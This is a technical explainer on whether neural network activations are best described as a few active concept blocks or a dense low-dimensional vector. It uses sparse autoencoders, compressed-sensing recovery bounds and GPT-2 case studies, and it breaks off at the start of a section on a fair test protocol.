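# Block sparsity in neural network states: are activations a few active concept blocks or a dense low-dimensional vector?

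## The rival descriptions of an internal state

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer computes a list of $d$ numbers, called the *activation* and written $x$, for each position in the input (a word or piece of a word in a language model, a small patch of the picture in a vision model). The small GPT-2 language model has $d = 768$, and larger models have several thousand. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work internally, want to break $x$ into parts that a person can name. Reading the $d$ numbers one at a time rarely works, because a single number tends to respond to several unrelated properties of the input.

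There are two competing descriptions of $x$. In the *block sparsity* description, $x$ is a sum of contributions from a few concepts out of a very large number. Each concept has its own small subspace, called a *block*, and contributes nothing when the concept is absent from the input. In the *dense low-dimensional* description, $x$ is a point in a single space with fewer than $d$ dimensions, and every coordinate of that space is active on every input.

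### Directions, subspaces and the tools that find them

A *direction* is a unit vector in activation space, and its dot product with $x$ measures how far $x$ extends along it. Scaling and adding $b$ independent directions in every possible way gives a *subspace* of dimension $b$, which is a line when $b = 1$ and a plane when $b = 2$. A *feature* is a property of the input that the activation represents, such as "this text is in French".

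Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define the *linear representation hypothesis* as the claim that $x \approx \sum_j \rho_j w_j$, where $x$ is the activation, $\rho_j$ is the value of feature $j$ on the given input and $w_j$ is a fixed direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, point out that the hypothesis has historically combined the claim that every feature lies along a line with the claim that each activation is a sparse sum, in which most of the $\rho_j$ are zero. They dispute only the first claim, since some features seem to need two or more dimensions. Block sparsity also allows multidimensional features and keeps the sparse sum, which the dense description drops.

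*Superposition* is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. A small example from Shi and colleagues shows why it depends on sparsity. Three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and each has a value of zero or more. The reading along one feature's direction includes minus one half of each other feature's value. If only one feature is active, setting negative readings to zero removes this interference. If all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active.

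*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first $r$ components give the $r$-dimensional linear summary with the smallest squared error.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small model that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder computes the values of many learned units, or *latents*, and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder reconstructs $x$ by multiplying each nonzero latent's direction by its value and adding the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error and either penalises active latents or keeps only the $k$ largest. The learned directions form the *dictionary*, which usually has many more than $d$ entries. The GPT-2 SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about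 32,000 latents for 768 dimensions. A *linear probe*, by contrast, is trained on labelled data. The researcher chooses a property in advance, collects activations with and without it, and fits one weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ to predict the property.

### Formulas for the rivals

The dense description is

$$x = Uc + \varepsilon,$$

where $U$ is a fixed matrix with $r$ columns, $c$ is a list of $r$ coordinates that changes from input to input, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) works with a stylised version: a constant amount along one stable direction, plus Gaussian variation spread evenly over all the other directions of a subspace. With probability one, none of those varying coordinates is exactly zero.

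The direction-sparse description, which underlies SAEs, is

$$x = \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $S$ is the set of active latents, $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $z_j$ is a single number. The block-sparse description replaces each direction with a frame of $b$ directions. In the notation of Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*,

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon,$$

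where $D_g$ stacks the $b$ directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ holds $b$ numbers. (They write activations as rows, so the code stands on the left; transposing $Uc$ gives it the same form.) The set $S$ contains $k$ of the $G$ blocks, with $k$ much smaller than $G$, and it changes with the input. Different blocks may overlap, but only slightly. The *block coherence* $\mu$, the largest cosine between unit vectors taken from two different blocks, measures by how much.

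These formulas are settings of one family with three parameters.

| Description | Blocks $G$ | Active blocks $k$ | Block size $b$ | Numbers in use per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense low-dimensional | 1 | 1 | $r$ | $r$, always the same ones |
| Direction-sparse (SAE) | often more than $d$ | far fewer than $G$ | 1 | $k$, varying with the input |
| Block-sparse | many | far fewer than $G$ | small, above 1 | $kb$, varying with the input |

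So the dispute is over which values of $G$, $k$ and $b$ fit real activations best, and intermediate answers are possible. The correspondence is slightly inexact in two ways. A standard SAE uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so one latent covers only half a line, whereas the codes in the block formula of Fel and colleagues can take either sign. Blocks also need not all be the same size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives each feature its own dimension.

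Reconstruction accuracy alone cannot determine $G$, $b$ and $k$, because a model can reproduce every activation perfectly without explaining anything. This happens when $G = 1$ and $b = d$, which makes the model a change of coordinates, and when $b = 1$, $k = 1$ and the dictionary has one direction for every activation in the data set.

Every block-sparse activation is also a sum of $kb$ single directions, but block sparsity is the stricter hypothesis because it restricts which directions may be active together. In a dense model, one can rotate all $r$ coordinates and get an equally good $U$, so no single coordinate has a meaning of its own. A block model allows such rotations only within each block, which leaves the blocks themselves unchanged.

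Engels and colleagues offer a criterion for when two directions form a block rather than two separate features. A multi-dimensional feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift turns it into two statistically independent parts (such as latitude and longitude) or into parts that never occur together (such as breeds of dog, each with its own axis). Only an irreducible feature counts as a unit. A multi-dimensional Gaussian is always reducible, because a suitable rotation makes its coordinates independent. This criterion therefore splits the dense model with Gaussian coordinates into $r$ one-dimensional features, even though the model is one block if a block is defined as a set of coordinates that switch on and off together.

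There is also a hybrid:

$$x = Uc + \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon,$$

one dense block that is always on, plus sparse blocks. Ordinary SAEs already contain a trace of it, since their decoders add the same constant vector to every reconstruction. They also learn some latents that are active very often; *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sets the threshold for "dense" at more than 10 per cent of inputs. The hybrid deserves a place in any comparison, because activations with a real dense part and a real sparse part would make both of the pure descriptions look bad.

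### Where the descriptions come from

The sparse formula dates from *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), which described patches of natural images as sums of learned patterns and penalised spreading activity over many coefficients. The learned patterns were localised, oriented edges, much like those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. PCA on natural image patches gave patterns that covered the whole patch and mostly did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell.

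Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, represented features as subspaces instead of single directions. Their method, independent subspace analysis, makes the lengths of an image's projections onto different subspaces as independent as possible. Each length then indicates whether a pattern is present, whatever its exact phase or position, as the response of a complex cell does. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed a similar idea for regression by extending the lasso, which drives individual coefficients to zero, to groups of variables. Their group lasso penalises the length of each group's coefficient vector, so the variables in a group enter or leave the regression together.

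*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the SAEs of current interpretability research use the mathematical template of sparse coding, with activations in place of images. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) trace them to a 2022 toy experiment that recovered known ingredients from artificial sums, and to a 2023 follow-up on the small language model Pythia-70M. Block versions for network activations appeared in 2026. Dalili and Mahdavi built one for language models (SASA), and Fel and colleagues, a group centred on the company Goodfire, built a family of *block-sparse featurizers* (BSFs) and tried them on vision models. Fel, Kowal and Byun concede in a companion post, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that block sparsity is unlikely to be the right assumption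 everywhere.

### One activation written three ways

In a toy network with $d = 4$, the first two coordinates hold the day of the week as a point on a circle, the third holds "this text is in French", and the fourth is always zero. The circle is based on work by Engels and colleagues, who found the weekdays arranged in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. In their intervention experiments, they assigned day number $\alpha$ to the point $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$.

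Count Monday as 0. At the word "mercredi" (Wednesday, $\alpha = 2$) the angle is about 103 degrees. If the French feature has strength 2, the activation is

$$x = (-0.22,\ 0.97,\ 2,\ 0).$$

In block-sparse form, let $D_{\text{week}}$ hold the first two coordinate axes and $D_{\text{French}}$ the third. Then

$$x = (-0.22,\ 0.97)\,D_{\text{week}} + 2\,D_{\text{French}},$$

with two blocks active and three numbers in use.

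An SAE would probably learn one latent for French and one for each weekday, with the seven weekday directions around the circle. The activation is then $x = 1 \cdot d_{\text{Wed}} + 2 \cdot d_{\text{French}}$, with two latents active. The SAE could use the coordinate axes instead, but latent values cannot be negative, so it would need an extra latent for the $-0.22$. Three latents would then be active, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

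For the dense form, $r = 3$ is enough, and any basis of the three-dimensional space will do. Let $u_1$ be the first axis, $u_2$ the normalised sum of the second and third, and $u_3$ their normalised difference:

$$x = -0.22\,u_1 + 2.10\,u_2 - 0.72\,u_3.$$

All of these forms are exact, so telling them apart requires comparing several activations. For "Thursday" in an English text, $x = (-0.90,\ 0.43,\ 0,\ 0)$. The block form now needs only one block and the SAE form only one latent. The dense form still has three non-zero coordinates, $(-0.90,\ 0.31,\ 0.31)$, and the absence of French shows up only as an equality between the last two. The dense model could instead use the original axes, where French has its own coordinate and that coordinate is zero, but choosing a basis for its zeros is already sparse coding.

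The toy also shows how the SAE differs from the block, which covers the whole circle exactly with two numbers. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very late on" a given weekday lies part of the way around the circle towards the next day. A point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday is 25.7 degrees from the nearest weekday latent, and using that latent alone leaves an error of 43 per cent of the vector's length. To reduce the error, the SAE can activate two neighbouring latents or learn more of them. With one latent at a time, it needs 32 latents around the circle to keep the worst error below 10 per cent, and 315 to keep it below 1 per cent. Spreading one feature over several learned units in this way is called *feature splitting*.

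### A low-dimensional cloud, or few units per activation

The toy data occupy three of four dimensions and are also sparse. Whether the activations as a whole are low-dimensional is therefore a separate question from whether each activation uses few units. The two questions are easy to confuse.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that each 768-dimensional activation lies along one of the 768 axes, chosen at random with equal probability, and that the spread of values is the same on every axis. The activations then have full rank and equal variance in every direction, so PCA with 64 components leaves 92 per cent of the variance unexplained. Yet an axis label and a single number describe each activation perfectly. In the opposite case, where the activations form a Gaussian cloud in a ten-dimensional subspace, PCA with ten components describes them perfectly, and a sparse code of moderate size gains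 nothing.

PCA cannot tell such cases apart because it depends only on variances and correlations. Olshausen and Field point out that images with the same amplitude spectrum as natural scenes but randomised phases look like noise, yet their principal components look identical to those of natural scenes. They consider PCA appropriate where a Gaussian cloud describes the data well. Their own sparse code aimed to span the full space of image patches while using few patterns for each one.

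*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to separating the two questions for language models by comparing three methods. Each method gets 64 coefficients per activation, not counting the first principal component. Fixed PCA uses the next 64 components for every token. Adaptive PCA uses the 64 components with the largest squared values for each token. The SAE uses 64 latents from its dictionary. On GPT-2, fixed PCA left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, adaptive PCA 36 per cent and the SAE 14 per cent. The order was the same in all nine models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 69, 59 and 25 per cent.

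Fixed and adaptive PCA use the same axes, but adaptive PCA can choose among them for each token, so the drop between the two shows that different tokens put their weight on different coordinates. The further drop to the SAE is consistent with a larger, non-orthogonal dictionary. These results exclude only the dense model with $r = 64$. A dense model with $r = 300$ would leave less unexplained, and nobody has claimed that $r$ must be 64. The count of coefficients also omits the information needed to specify which 64 are in use, which fixed PCA does not require. The SAE results come from one random seed, and the evaluation used activations from the training set.

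The block size $b$ is the dimension *per concept*, as Fel and colleagues stress, and it does not limit the dimension of the whole cloud of activations. Thousands of two-dimensional blocks can fill all of a 768-dimensional space.

### What "better explained" can mean

A better description can mean a more economical one, which transmits activations to a given accuracy in fewer bits. The total, called the *description length*, includes the bits for the labels of the active units and for the dictionary. The dense model saves bits because it needs no labels and only a small dictionary, while the sparse models save bits by sending fewer numbers. Description length can compare all members of the family on one scale, but it doesn't measure whether the units correspond to anything.

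Another meaning is predicting concepts, or how accurately a unit of the description predicts whether a named property is present. Here the number of units needed matters more than the score of a probe on the whole activation. In the toy, a linear probe reads French perfectly from the dense coordinates, as $(c_2 - c_3)/\sqrt{2}$, but this is compatible with every description above. A single block or latent that predicts French equally well is evidence for the sparse descriptions. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence. For two rare on-off features stored in a single dimension as $x = f_1 - f_2$, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear reading explains half the variance of each feature however rare they are, while a ReLU reading approaches a perfect score as they become rarer.

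A method can also score highly on concepts without having found the network's own units. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activation to an account that predicts behaviour under changes it was not fitted to. Probing results rank near the bottom of that scale.

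The most demanding meaning concerns interventions, in which a researcher changes part of $x$ while the network runs and checks whether the description predicted the change in output. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* describes a simple intervention for SAEs that subtracts the contributions of chosen latents and leaves the rest of $x$ alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the toy example, changing Wednesday to Thursday in a French text means turning the weekday block by 51 degrees, or switching one latent off and another on. In dense coordinates, the same change moves $x$ from $(-0.22,\ 2.10,\ -0.72)$ to $(-0.90,\ 1.72,\ -1.11)$, so all three numbers change. Unlike the dense formula, the block description predicts that the output should remain French and that angles that fall between two days should act as times between them.

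Geometry alone does not guarantee success on this test. GPT-2 has the weekday and month circles, but Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 problems like "two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar problems with months. Mistral 7B, which also has the circles, solved 31 and 125. Because GPT-2 gets most of these problems wrong, a description may capture a circle in its activations correctly and still explain nothing about how it does calendar arithmetic.

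Different measures can also rank the same two models differently. In comparisons on GPT-2 with matched budgets, Dalili and Mahdavi found that their block method was better than an SAE at predicting the members of concept families from a small number of latent coordinates, but worse at reconstructing the activations.

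## How many dimensions block recovery needs

Comparing a block-sparse description with a dense one is informative only if the activation has enough dimensions to distinguish them. The activation's $d$ numbers have to determine both which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active and the $b$ coordinates inside each active block. As $k$ grows with $d$ and $b$ fixed, we first lose the guarantee that a fast algorithm finds the right blocks. Then the answer stops being unique, and finally the fit is no longer evidence of block sparsity. The derivations are easier in the reverse order.

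### When any vector fits

If $kb \ge d$ and the blocks are *generic*, meaning that they have no special alignment with one another, then any $k$ blocks span the whole space. They can reconstruct any vector exactly, even a random one, so zero reconstruction error is not evidence of sparsity in this case.

A good fit becomes evidence for block sparsity only gradually as $kb$ falls below $d$. If $x$ is noise with equal variance in every direction, $k$ blocks picked without looking at $x$ capture a fraction $kb/d$ of its variance on average, and picking the best $k$ blocks for each vector captures more.

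### When only one set of blocks fits

Uniqueness is a classical question in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009) show in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* that, when the dictionary is known, a code with at most $k$ active blocks is unique if and only if no nonzero code with at most $2k$ active blocks produces the zero vector.

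This holds because, if two different $k$-block codes produce the same $x$, their difference is a nonzero code with at most $2k$ active blocks that produces zero. Conversely, any nonzero $2k$-block code that produces zero splits into two halves, and moving one half to the other side of the equation gives two different $k$-block codes for the same vector.

So every set of $2k$ blocks must be linearly independent, which requires

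$$2kb \le d.$$

For example, when $d = 16$, $b = 3$ and $k = 3$, six blocks contain 18 directions in a 16-dimensional space. Some combination of these directions, with coefficients that are not all zero, therefore sums to zero, so at least one activation has two explanations.

This condition rules out ambiguity for every possible activation, which may be more than a researcher needs. If $kb$ lies between $d/2$ and $d$ and the blocks are generic, the spans of two different sets of $k$ blocks intersect in a subspace smaller than either span. An activation drawn at random from one span almost never lies exactly in the other, so ambiguous activations exist but are rare. Noise makes ambiguity more of a concern, because an activation can lie close to many spans without lying in them, and there are about $7 \times 10^{53}$ ways to choose 20 blocks out of 4,096.

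Interpretability researchers also have to learn the dictionary, which may not be unique even if codes are unique once the dictionary is known. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) addresses this problem for single directions with non-negative coefficients and at most $K$ active features. Its theorem requires the features to occur in a sufficiently rich set of combinations. It covers dictionaries that describe every activation exactly and are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no alternative reduces the number of entries or the description length without increasing the other. Any such dictionary that differs from the true one uses at least $2K$ features on some input.

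A dense basis can be this kind of alternative, since it has fewer entries than an overcomplete dictionary and uses more of them at a time. The theorem therefore allows a dense description but sets a lower bound on its number of active coordinates.

### When a fast algorithm finds the blocks

Trying every set of $k$ blocks is out of the question at realistic sizes. Eldar and colleagues analyse two practical methods. One minimises the sum of the lengths of the block codes, subject to reproducing $x$. The other, block orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the block onto which $x$ has the longest projection, refits all the blocks picked so far, subtracts the result and repeats on the remainder. For blocks with orthonormal directions, both methods recover the correct code whenever

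$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

(Eldar and colleagues divide their coherence by the block length. The formula here uses $\mu$ as the largest cosine itself.)

The condition comes from comparing the projections of $x$ onto active and inactive blocks. Let $a$ be the length of the largest active block's code. The projection of $x$ onto that block has length at least $a - (k-1)\mu a$, because each of the other $k-1$ active blocks can cancel at most $\mu a$. The projection onto an inactive block has length at most $k\mu a$. Matching pursuit therefore always picks an active block if $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above. The remainder after refitting is still a combination of the active blocks, so the same argument applies at each step, and the method finishes in at most $k$ steps. If the directions inside a block are not orthogonal, the guarantee holds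 only for smaller $k$.

The recovery condition implies the uniqueness condition. Iverson and O (2025) prove in *Dimension-counting bounds for equi-isoclinic subspaces* that any $\lceil 1/\mu \rceil$ blocks of coherence $\mu$ are linearly independent, where the brackets mean rounding up. Any $k$ that satisfies the recovery condition has $2k \le \lceil 1/\mu \rceil$, so every $2k$ blocks are linearly independent.

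### How small the overlap can be

It remains to find out how small $\mu$ can be when $G$ blocks share $d$ dimensions. If $Gb \le d$, all the blocks can be mutually orthogonal and $\mu = 0$. Once $Gb$ exceeds $d$, some overlap is unavoidable, and Calderbank, Thompson and Xie (2013), in *On Block Coherence of Frames*, give the lower bound

$$\mu^2 \ge \frac{Gb - d}{d(G-1)}.$$

They derive it from a theorem about packing subspaces, but there is also a direct proof. Let $P_g$ be the projection onto block $g$, and let $P$ be the sum of all $G$ projections.

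1. Each $P_g$ has trace $b$, so $P$ has trace $Gb$. This is the sum of the $d$ eigenvalues of $P$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so $\operatorname{tr}(P^2) \ge G^2b^2/d$.
2. Expanding the square gives $\operatorname{tr}(P^2) = Gb + \sum_{g \ne h} \operatorname{tr}(P_gP_h)$. Each term in the sum adds up $b$ squared cosines between two blocks, none larger than $\mu^2$, so $\operatorname{tr}(P^2) \le Gb + G(G-1)b\mu^2$.
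3. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $Gb$ gives $1 + (G-1)\mu^2 \ge Gb/d$, which is the bound.

As $G$ grows, the right-hand side tends to $b/d$. The best possible coherence for a very large dictionary is therefore $\sqrt{b/d}$, and the recovery guarantee stops near $k = \frac{1}{2}(1 + \sqrt{d/b})$. The uniqueness limit grows in proportion to $d$, whereas the guarantee grows only with its square root. For blocks of size $b = 3$ the limits are:

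| Dimensions $d$ | Any vector fits from $k$ = | Unique for every activation up to $k$ = | Fast recovery guaranteed up to $k$ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| 768 | 256 | 128 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 1,366 | 682 | 18 |

The last column uses the limit for very many blocks. The figure can be slightly better for a finite dictionary, and would be 19 with 100,000 blocks in 4,096 dimensions. The top rows matter for toy models, where a 16-dimensional state with only two active blocks lies outside the guarantee.

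The entries in that column are also upper limits on the guarantee, since they assume an ideal packing. Equality in the bound requires every pair of blocks to meet at the same angle in every direction, and the projections to add up to a multiple of the identity. Autoencoder training does not enforce these conditions. Iverson and O add a second lower bound, $\mu \ge 1/\lfloor d/b \rfloor$, but for dictionaries with thousands of blocks it improves on the packing bound only when the blocks barely outnumber $d/b$ or when two blocks together have more dimensions than the space ($2b > d$).

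### The budget of a block model on GPT-2

SASA, the block autoencoder for language models, ran on GPT-2 with 4,096 blocks of up to six dimensions and 20 blocks active at a time. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, $k = 128$ active blocks would be enough to fit any vector. If the blocks are generic, the decomposition of every activation is unique up to $k = 64$. SASA's 20 active blocks are well below both limits, but the packing bound gives $\mu \ge 0.087$, so the recovery guarantee covers at most $k = 6$.

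A better arrangement of the blocks cannot close this gap. A guarantee at $k = 20$ requires $\mu < 1/39$. By the packing bound, at most 139 six-dimensional blocks can overlap that little in 768 dimensions, compared with 128 that fit with no overlap. To keep all 4,096 blocks, the state would need more than 6,656 dimensions. Shrinking each block to a single direction does not help enough either, since the guarantee for 4,096 directions reaches only $k = 15$.

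The hypothesis underlying Dalili and Mahdavi's theory includes the condition $k < \frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. The hypothesis is about the network's features, whose number and dimensions are unknown, while $G$, $b$ and $k$ are settings of the autoencoder. But if these settings are close to the true values for GPT-2, the condition fails.

The guarantee also falls short for ordinary SAEs. With 32,000 single directions in 768 dimensions, it ends at $k = 14$, and SAEs often use several times as many active latents. Blocks extend the guarantee if we count coordinates instead of units, since six blocks of six dimensions hold 36 coordinates. For one fixed dictionary, Eldar and colleagues show that a method that uses the grouping of directions into blocks has a guarantee at least as good as one that treats the directions separately, provided that the directions inside each block are orthogonal.

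### Recovery beyond the guarantee

The condition on $\mu$ is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. It covers the worst case, in which all the active blocks overlap as much as possible with the same inactive block and their contributions to it point in the same direction. Most sets of blocks don't overlap this way, and recovery usually still works far beyond the range that the condition guarantees.

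Results for random dictionaries describe the typical case better. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) shows that block versions of two standard algorithms need a number of random measurements proportional to $kb$, the number of coordinates in use. In the present setting the measurements are the $d$ numbers of the activation. Identifying the active blocks adds a smaller term. There are roughly $(G/k)^k$ ways to choose them, and the dimension has to grow with the logarithm of that number, so the full scaling is

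$$d \gtrsim kb + k\log(G/k),$$

up to a constant factor. For SASA's settings the two terms are 120 and 106 (with natural logarithms), for a total of 226 against 768 available dimensions. Recovery is therefore plausible if the constant is below about 3.4. Without the block structure, the same 120 coordinates would be scattered among 24,576, and the usual scaling for ordinary sparsity, $kb\log(G/k)$, would come to 639. This is the strongest theoretical argument for using blocks where they exist, because it lowers the number of dimensions needed by almost a factor of three.

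A random dictionary also shows how pessimistic the worst-case condition is. Calderbank and colleagues prove that randomly oriented blocks, cut from random orthonormal bases, have coherence within a small multiple of the optimum when all the dimensions grow in proportion. For 4,096 random six-dimensional blocks in 768 dimensions, a standard extreme-value estimate puts the largest of the 8.4 million pairwise cosines at about 0.28. At that coherence the guarantee covers only $k = 2$, although the scaling for random dictionaries suggests that $k = 20$ may be feasible.

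Neither result establishes how many dimensions block recovery needs in a trained network. Related concepts tend to have related directions, so the network's blocks are not random, and the dictionary has to be learned from the same activations it is meant to explain.

### The cost of reading with a single linear map

Matching pursuit and minimising code lengths both take many steps. An SAE's encoder is much simpler. It computes one weighted sum per latent and then applies a fixed nonlinearity, and a network layer reads its input in a similar way. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many extra dimensions are needed for such a simple method to work.

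They separate two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. *Linear representation* is the sum of fixed directions from the linear representation hypothesis, written here as $x = \sum_j z_j a_j$ for $m$ features. *Linear accessibility* means that a single dot product with some probe vector $p_i$ returns the value $z_i$ to within an error $\varepsilon$. The probe's reading is

$$\langle p_i, x\rangle = z_i\langle p_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\langle p_i, a_j\rangle,$$

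and the last sum is interference from the other active features.

If at most $k$ features are active, with values between $-1$ and $1$, keeping every overlap $\langle p_i, a_j\rangle$ with $i \neq j$ below $\varepsilon/k$ keeps the interference in a linear readout below $\varepsilon$. Random directions achieve this when $d$ is of order $k^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$. Decoding by sparse optimisation needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, so its requirement grows roughly with $k$ rather than $k^2$. Both requirements grow only logarithmically with $m$, so a state can represent many more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active together.

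No choice of directions and probes can avoid the roughly quadratic growth of the dimension with $k$. The numbers $\langle p_i, a_j\rangle$ form a matrix of rank at most $d$, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry, and the same holds for the submatrix on any sufficiently large subset of the features. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then shows that some probe has large overlaps with at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating those $k$ features together pushes the probe's reading off by more than $\varepsilon$. The dimension therefore has to be at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$.

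The explicit constants in the random construction are so restrictive that, for 4,096 features in 768 dimensions and an error tolerance of one half, it covers only $k = 2$. Like the coherence guarantee, this is a sufficient condition for the worst case, so larger $k$ may work on most inputs.

Garg and colleagues also prove that a bias and an increasing activation function do not improve the order of growth, even if the task is only to decide whether an on-off feature is present. The result covers a ReLU encoder but not one that keeps the $k$ largest latents, because that encoder compares latents with one another.

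The theorem is about single directions, but its lower bound also applies to blocks, with $G$ in place of $m$, because a block model must still be able to read a single direction chosen from each block. Block-sparse featurizers select blocks by the length of the code, which is not a linear reading, so selection may work better than the bound suggests. But the coordinates inside the selected blocks still come from one linear map, so they contain interference unless the method refits them after selection.

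An iterative algorithm might extract more active features from an activation than the next layer could read in one step, so a successful recovery would not show that the next layer can read all of those features in one step. Garg and colleagues leave open what more complex decoders, such as two-layer networks, can read.

Their results also complicate the use of coherence as a test, because a dictionary can have a coherence close to 1 and still allow accurate linear reading. They construct an example by adding one large shared vector to every direction $a_i$ and a second, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every linear probe. The directions $a_i$ then all point nearly the same way, but the probes can still read them. If the directions and probes all have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, however, different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

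### Curved concepts use more of the budget

In all of these limits, $b$ is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains a concept. It can be much larger than the number of quantities that vary. The circle of weekdays has one varying quantity, the angle, and spans two dimensions. A curve with higher harmonics,

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \ldots,\ \cos nt,\ \sin nt),$$

still has a single varying quantity, but it spans $2n$ dimensions, because none of these functions is a linear combination of the others.

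Larger blocks reduce the number that can be active at once. In 768 dimensions, the limit for every activation to have a unique decomposition is 192 active circles, but only 19 active curves with ten harmonics each. For large dictionaries, the recovery guarantee falls from 10 active circles to 3 active curves. If the higher harmonics are weak, a small block captures most of the curve, and the rest becomes reconstruction error.

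Fel and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a concept lies in a low-dimensional subspace is stronger than assuming it has low intrinsic dimension. They expect trained networks to satisfy the stronger assumption because concepts with large spans would have to overlap, and training pushes the network to reduce interference. This conjecture is reasonable, but it depends on how often the concepts are active together, since two concepts that never occur in the same input can share dimensions with little interference.

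One argument for blocks over single directions is also weaker when a concept is a curve that bends through many dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if an SAE may use only $q$ directions at a time for a feature that spans $s > q$ dimensions, the number of directions it needs grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(s-q)/q}$, where $t$ is the strength of the feature and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. With $q = 1$ and $s = 20$, the exponent is 19. However, they assume that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace, and a curve does not. Because a curve has finite length, the number of single directions needed to cover it grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions it spans. A set of single directions placed along the curve may therefore describe such a concept more compactly than one 20-dimensional block.

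The theorem's extension to several active features again requires $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, and it adds an error of $\mu kt$ for interference. With SASA's settings on GPT-2, that error would be at least $1.74t$, which is larger than the feature itself, so the bound would be uninformative.

### Checking incoherence on a learned dictionary

Recovery depends on $k$ and $\mu$, so it would help to measure both on a real network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempt this for single directions in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on activations from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, taken at the breaks between reasoning steps in its answers to 500 mathematics problems. Under their theorem, the SAE's decoder recovers the true dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries, if the true directions have coherence at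 most $\mu$ and the number of active ones satisfies $k < c/\mu$ for a universal constant $c$.

The true dictionary can't be observed, so Zhang and colleagues checked these assumptions on the learned one. They took $\mu$ to be the largest cosine between two decoder directions and $k$ to be the number of latents the SAE used to reconstruct each activation. They report that both are within the theoretical limits. They also report low reconstruction error, which they regard as a reason to trust the learned dictionary as a proxy for the true one.

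The check is close to circular because the training objective penalises active latents, which makes the reconstructions sparse by construction. An SAE trained with a strong enough penalty on a dense Gaussian cloud would also have few active latents per activation. The low reconstruction error does show that sums of a few directions approximate the activations well. But it does not show that the network itself uses those directions, which is what the theorem is supposed to justify.

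A reader also cannot verify the inequality $k < c/\mu$, because Zhang and colleagues never give a value for $c$. Their proof suggests that $c$ is about one half, since it requires $(2k-1)\mu < 1$ when there is no noise, the same condition that Eldar and colleagues give for blocks of size one. The packing bound does not rule out meeting this condition here. The 2,048 directions only slightly outnumber the 1,536 dimensions of the model's activations, and an ideal arrangement would allow $k$ up to 39. A learned dictionary will usually have a much higher coherence, since a single pair of similar latents is enough to raise the maximum.

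The proof can also underestimate interference. The theorem requires every active coefficient to have size at least $\alpha$, but the proof bounds the interference as if every coefficient were exactly $\alpha$. A coefficient ten times larger would interfere ten times as much and could hide a weak feature or make an inactive one appear active. Matching pursuit can cope with such differences because it removes the strongest contributions before it looks for weaker ones. A single pass through an encoder with a fixed threshold has no such step, so whether the theorem applies would depend on the spread of the coefficients as well as on $k$ and $\mu$, even with the true dictionary.

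## How to set up a fair test

An SAE produces sparse codes whatever the data, so a fair test compares rival models on the same activations and repeats the comparison on artificial data with a known structure. The numbers below assume GPT-2's 768 dimensions, but the protocol applies to any layer of any network.

### Five models for the same activations

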